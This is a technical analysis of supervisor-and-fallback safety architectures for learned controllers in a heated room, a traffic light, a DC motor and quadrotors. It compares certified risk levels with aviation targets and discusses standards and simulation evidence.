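
### Deliberately bad and random controllers

In the heated room, the fallback alone kept 99.18% of runs safe, so letting the always-off controller act in 19% of the steps lowered that figure by 0.16 percentage points. No tolerance would have let this controller act in much more than half of the steps, because at 20 °C the heater has to run at full power about half the time to replace the heat the room loses.

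In the traffic example, six cars enter through the open entrance every six seconds, and three more enter through the other entrance if its light is green. Zhong and colleagues used an unverified controller that alternates between green and red regardless of traffic density. The fallback alone was safe in 99.989% of runs.

Half of the alternating controller's proposals are for a red light, which is normally the safest choice, yet the supervisor accepted only 8.5% of all proposals. Under the history-based rule, once a run has used up its allowance, the supervisor refuses every proposal, even one that matches the fallback's action. In that case the proposed action is taken anyway, so the acceptance rate understates how often the controller's proposals matched what was done.

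The traffic figures cannot come from the parameters printed in the paper. With those values and a permanent red light, the density would average 15 with a standard deviation of about 1.8. It would exceed the limit of 20 about 19 times in 8,186 steps, so almost every run would fail. Either a printed parameter is wrong or the simulation used a different model.

In the two-car test, the unverified controller picks its inputs at random from the permitted range. On its own, it completed the task in 55.87% of runs. The supervisor accepted 27.27% of its proposals, and Zhong and colleagues report that the supervised system met the required 90%. The gap between the cars starts at 2.5, already inside the target range of 0 to 3, so the controller mostly has to keep the gap small.

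The first quadrotor simulation also used random inputs, both for the quadrotor and for the ground vehicle it follows. Without a supervisor, every run broke the rule within a minute. Zhong and colleagues still found that about 70% of the random proposals were acceptable, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that a controller is doing anything useful. Each random acceleration lasts a tenth of a second and changes the speed by at most 0.25 metres per second, so the quadrotor can often recover from it.

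### Trained networks

The motor's network learned through deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous inputs, to follow a target speed. For most of the seven-minute test, the target is 2.1π radians per second, but it drops to 1.78π for 50 seconds. The lower limit is then 1.75π, so the margin is only 0.094 radians per second, which is smaller than ε, the 0.114 that the designers allow for the difference between the motor and its grid model.

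Every run broke the rule without the supervisor, and none did with it. The supervisor rejected about 15% of the proposals. The 50 seconds at the low target make up 12% of the run, so most of the rejections may have occurred there. If so, the supervisor intervened mainly where the operator's request was close to unsafe, and a finer grid could reduce rejections. A 60 × 60 grid would lower ε to 0.076, below the margin.

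In the second quadrotor simulation, the network sets target positions and speeds, and a simple controller turns them into accelerations. The vehicle follows a fixed cloverleaf path. The network never broke the rule in 10,000 unsupervised runs, but the supervisor overrode more than 7% of its proposals. Zhong and colleagues attribute the overrides to the assumption that the vehicle always responds in the most harmful way. The simulated vehicle didn't do so, because its path was fixed.

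### The test with a real quadrotor

On the real quadrotor, the supervisor accepted 2.5% of the network's proposals for the east axis and 8% for the north axis. The quadrotor stayed within the limits with the supervisor, but drifted more than half a metre from the vehicle without it.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the drop from over 92% may be due to a mismatch between the training model and the physical system. They left environmental noise and disturbances out of the training because including them makes it hard for the training to converge. However, they had already measured the noise on the test-bed for use in the supervisor's model, so the supervisor accounted for noise that the network had not been trained to handle.

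The acceptance rate alone does not show which check refused the proposals. The network may have asked for accelerations that would break the match with the finite model, or the run may have used up its allowance early and excluded the network from then on. Better training could help in both cases, but a different way of recording past risks would help only in the second.

The paper lists the real quadrotor as 100% safe with the supervisor and 0% without it, but each percentage seems to come from a single run. A minute contains 600 decisions, and the reported acceptance rates of 2.5% and 8% correspond to exactly 15 and 48 of them. The earlier preprint gives the same acceptance rates but marks the safety percentages as not applicable. One successful run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure probability up to 95%.

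The test shows that the supervisor and fallback work on real hardware. It is much weaker evidence that a learned controller can be used safely, because the network was in control for only a few seconds of the minute.

### Risk per hour

The required levels are hard to compare because the periods differ. If a period lasts T hours and every new period starts with the same bound η, the risk over one hour is

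1 − (1 − η)^(1/T)

The last column compares the result with a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

| System | Tolerance | Risk per hour | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | 1% in 6 hours | 0.17% | 1.7 million |
| Traffic light | 0.05% in 13.64 hours | 0.0037% | 37,000 |
| DC motor | 0.1% in 7 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5 million |
| Quadrotor, one axis | 1% in 1 minute | 45% | 450 million |

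The motor's tolerance is stricter than the room's, but it covers only seven minutes, so the motor's hourly risk is higher. For the quadrotor, 99% per minute is very little protection over an hour. If both axes failed independently and as often as their tolerance allows, the hourly risk would be about 70%.

These are the risks the designers agreed to tolerate, and the systems may be much safer. The conversion also assumes that each period ends in a state from which the same bound holds again. None of the papers tries to prove this.

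### The aviation target

The billion-hour rate comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the safety of aircraft systems. The FAA sorts failures by severity and allows the following average probabilities per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
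| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

This standard means that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. It is too strict for the heating example, where a failure can mean a room at 18.9 °C. But of the four systems, only the traffic light has an hourly tolerance within the range that the FAA allows for minor failures. The room's tolerance is slightly above that range, and the other two are far above it.

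A supervised controller would not have to reach 10⁻⁹ alone if other protections could prevent a crash when it failed. A controller that fails once in 100,000 hours would be enough if it had an independent backup that fails once in 10,000 demands. However, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it asks applicants to look for common causes that could disable several protections at once.

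In the Safe-visor architecture, the fallback's actions and the supervisor's risk estimates come from the same finite model, so an error in that model could affect both. *GURU* describes a similar concern about digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is that identical copies share a software fault. The established defence there is to use different designs.

The FAA also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is this unlikely, because the inputs and methods are too uncertain. For software too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more serious. A bound of 10⁻⁹ from a supervisor's model would therefore be only part of the evidence.

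### Standards for run-time assurance

Aviation has a standard for the supervisor pattern, which engineers call run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an unassured "complex function", a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The monitor and switch together correspond to the supervisor, and the recovery function corresponds to the fallback. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its worked examples include an autopilot based on machine learning and a system that prevents collisions with the ground.

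ASTM sets no single failure probability for all systems. A safety assessment of the particular aircraft determines how rigorously engineers must develop each component. The approach is meant to let them change the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this benefit "separation", because the safety case depends on the gate and not on the component that generates the actions. The paper argues that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it.

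Rules for the learned component are less settled. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a June presentation, listed it for publication at the end of 2026, and in November *GURU* still described it as in development.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely within a declared operating domain. This evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency will at first limit how critical such systems may be and exclude continuous learning.

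According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The motor and quadrotor controllers both use networks trained with reinforcement learning.

### What limits the certified level

Because of the noise, no design can reduce the probability of failure below a certain minimum. In the heated room, that minimum is about six in ten million per step, which adds up to 0.0023% over six hours, or about four in a million per hour. This hourly rate is nearly 4,000 times the aviation target.

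The floor is also very sensitive to the size of the noise. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.15 °C would lower the floor to about two in ten billion per hour, below the target. But that figure is mostly a consequence of assuming Gaussian noise, because it depends on the exact shape of the bell curve more than six standard deviations from its centre, where no realistic set of measurements contains any data.

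The room's actual tolerance is far above this floor because runs may start at 19.01 °C. From that temperature, the fallback has a 0.82% risk, most of which comes from the first nine minutes, before the room has warmed up. A run that starts at 20 °C has a risk of about 0.002%, so a designer who could guarantee a warm start could certify a much higher safety level with the same heater and noise.

The horizon and the tolerance also depend on each other. The 13.64-hour horizon for the road is the longest over which the fallback could meet the tolerance from every safe state. Certifying a longer horizon would have required a higher tolerance or a smaller set of starting states.

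Noise hardly matters in the motor. Its standard deviation is 0.01 radians per second per step, and the middle of the narrower speed band is 0.785 radians per second from either limit, or 78 standard deviations. The equivalent distance for the room is five standard deviations. The main restriction on the motor is the grid, since ε removes part of the band. The fallback could probably exceed the required 99.9% from the middle of the band, so the designers could have set a higher requirement.

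### Why the observed safety is often higher than required

The supervised room controller failed in 0.98% of runs, against an allowed 1%, and the road controller in 0.042%, against 0.05%. Both rates are close to their limits because the controllers were bad enough to use most of the risk the supervisor allowed, and because neither calculation included a margin for grid error. The room controller failed about 9,800 times in a million runs, which is 200 failures, or about two standard deviations, below the limit.

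The motor and the quadrotor had no failures in simulation, for several reasons:

- The designers enlarged the unsafe set by ε, so the supervisor counts some states as failures when the real system is still within its limits.
- The quadrotor's supervisor prepares for the most harmful vehicle, but the simulated vehicles moved at random or followed a fixed path.
- The supervisor also refuses proposals that would break the match with the finite model, whether or not they are dangerous.
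- The fallback may need only a small part of the tolerance, and the network may not use the rest.

When the observed safety level is well above the required one, the difference comes partly from the supervisor refusing harmless proposals, which reduces the learned controller's control. In the quadrotor simulation, the supervisor refused harmless proposals in more than 7% of the network's decisions.

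### What 100,000 clean simulations can show

By the 3/n rule, 100,000 runs without a failure give a 95% confidence limit of 0.003% on the failure probability per run. This is over 30 times lower than the motor's required level and over 300 times lower than the quadrotor's. The limits per hour are higher, at about 0.026% for the motor, based on 11,667 simulated hours, and about 0.18% for the quadrotor, based on 1,667 hours of random runs.

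Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by the same method would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of operation. Simulations run faster than real time, but they would still require many runs, and they cannot reveal an error in the equation or noise of the model behind the guarantee because the simulated motor uses the same ones. They do test the supervisor's software and the reasoning from the model to the bound.

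The simulations also test only one opponent. Zhong and colleagues did not simulate the most harmful vehicle because its strategy is hard to work out. The model differs from the real world too. The quadrotor's network was safe in all 10,000 unsupervised simulations but failed when it flew the real quadrotor.

### Levels in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly certify lower safety levels over shorter periods, though for harder problems. Mazouz and co-authors certified 87% for a car and 95% for a quadrotor over ten steps. Spread evenly, the risk per step is 1.4% for the car and 0.5% for the quadrotor. The motor's tolerance corresponds to a risk of about one in 20 million per step.

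Most of the remaining risk for the car and the quadrotor seems to come from the systems themselves, so the gap reflects the test problems more than the methods.

Guarantees from data are in a similar range. Wu and co-authors obtained 94.1% without a time limit, and Baheri and Wei obtained 92.8% to 97.7% for a grid world. All of these are well below the 99.9999% that Badings and co-authors reached in 2024 for reach-avoid tasks.

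The reliability of a high safety level from a learned certificate depends on how well the certificate has been checked. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) points out that when both the controller and the barrier function are learned from data, the barrier's growth condition can appear to hold on the training data but fail elsewhere. The paper proposes a monitor that collects statistical evidence during operation and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour no longer supports the barrier. An operator can use the alarm to decide when to stop relying on the certified level, though monitoring doesn't raise that level.

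### Tolerance against acceptance

A higher tolerance should let the learned controller act more often. Each Safe-visor study uses a single tolerance, so the published results don't reveal how much more. The three-state machine gives an idea. Suppose the supervisor uses the risk account, the horizon is ten steps, and the learned controller always proposes the fast action. In a run that never leaves the middle, the supervisor accepts this many proposals:

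| Tolerance | Fast actions accepted out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.47% | No guarantee possible |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 2% | 4 |
| 3% | 6 |
| 4% | 8 |
| 4.7% or more | 10 |

Each fast action adds about 0.47 percentage points of risk, except the last, which adds none. When the risk tolerance is above 4.7%, the supervisor does not need to intervene. Below that, acceptance rises roughly in proportion to the tolerance left after subtracting the fallback's own risk.

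For the heated room, the fallback leaves only 0.18 of the one percentage point when the run starts at 19.01 °C. From 20 °C, it would leave nearly all of it. A better starting state, a stronger heater or a less noisy plant can give the learned controller more freedom without changing the tolerance. A tighter bound can too, because the supervisor then no longer counts nonexistent risks against the controller.

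How much an override reduces task performance depends on what the fallback does. The quadrotor's fallback keeps it close to the vehicle, which is nearly all of its task, so a run with 97.5% overrides on one axis can still look successful. A fallback that kept a delivery drone hovering in a safe place would never deliver the parcel. A designer therefore needs to know the loss in task performance as well as the acceptance rate.

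### Would training under supervision help?

A network that trains with the supervisor in place can learn which proposals the supervisor rejects and find other ways to do the task. In principle, training this way need not reduce performance any more than the tolerance itself does, as Hamel-De le Court and co-authors proved for their shield with exact least risks.

The Safe-visor experiments don't test this, because Zhong and colleagues trained their networks separately. They present the separation as an advantage, because the guarantee is meant to hold for any training method. In at least one case, on the real quadrotor, separate training led to low acceptance.

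Training under supervision may also leave the network's acceptance rate low. If the fallback gets the network out of every dangerous situation without a penalty, training does little to teach the network to avoid them. A small penalty for each override would counter this, but too large a penalty could make the network as conservative as the fallback.

The quadrotor would be a good test case. The designers could train two networks in the supervisor's model with the measured noise, one without the supervisor and one with it active. Flying both would separate the benefit of realistic noise from the benefit of training with the supervisor. If the supervisor accepted most proposals from the network trained without it, the problem was the training model, as Zhong and colleagues suspect.
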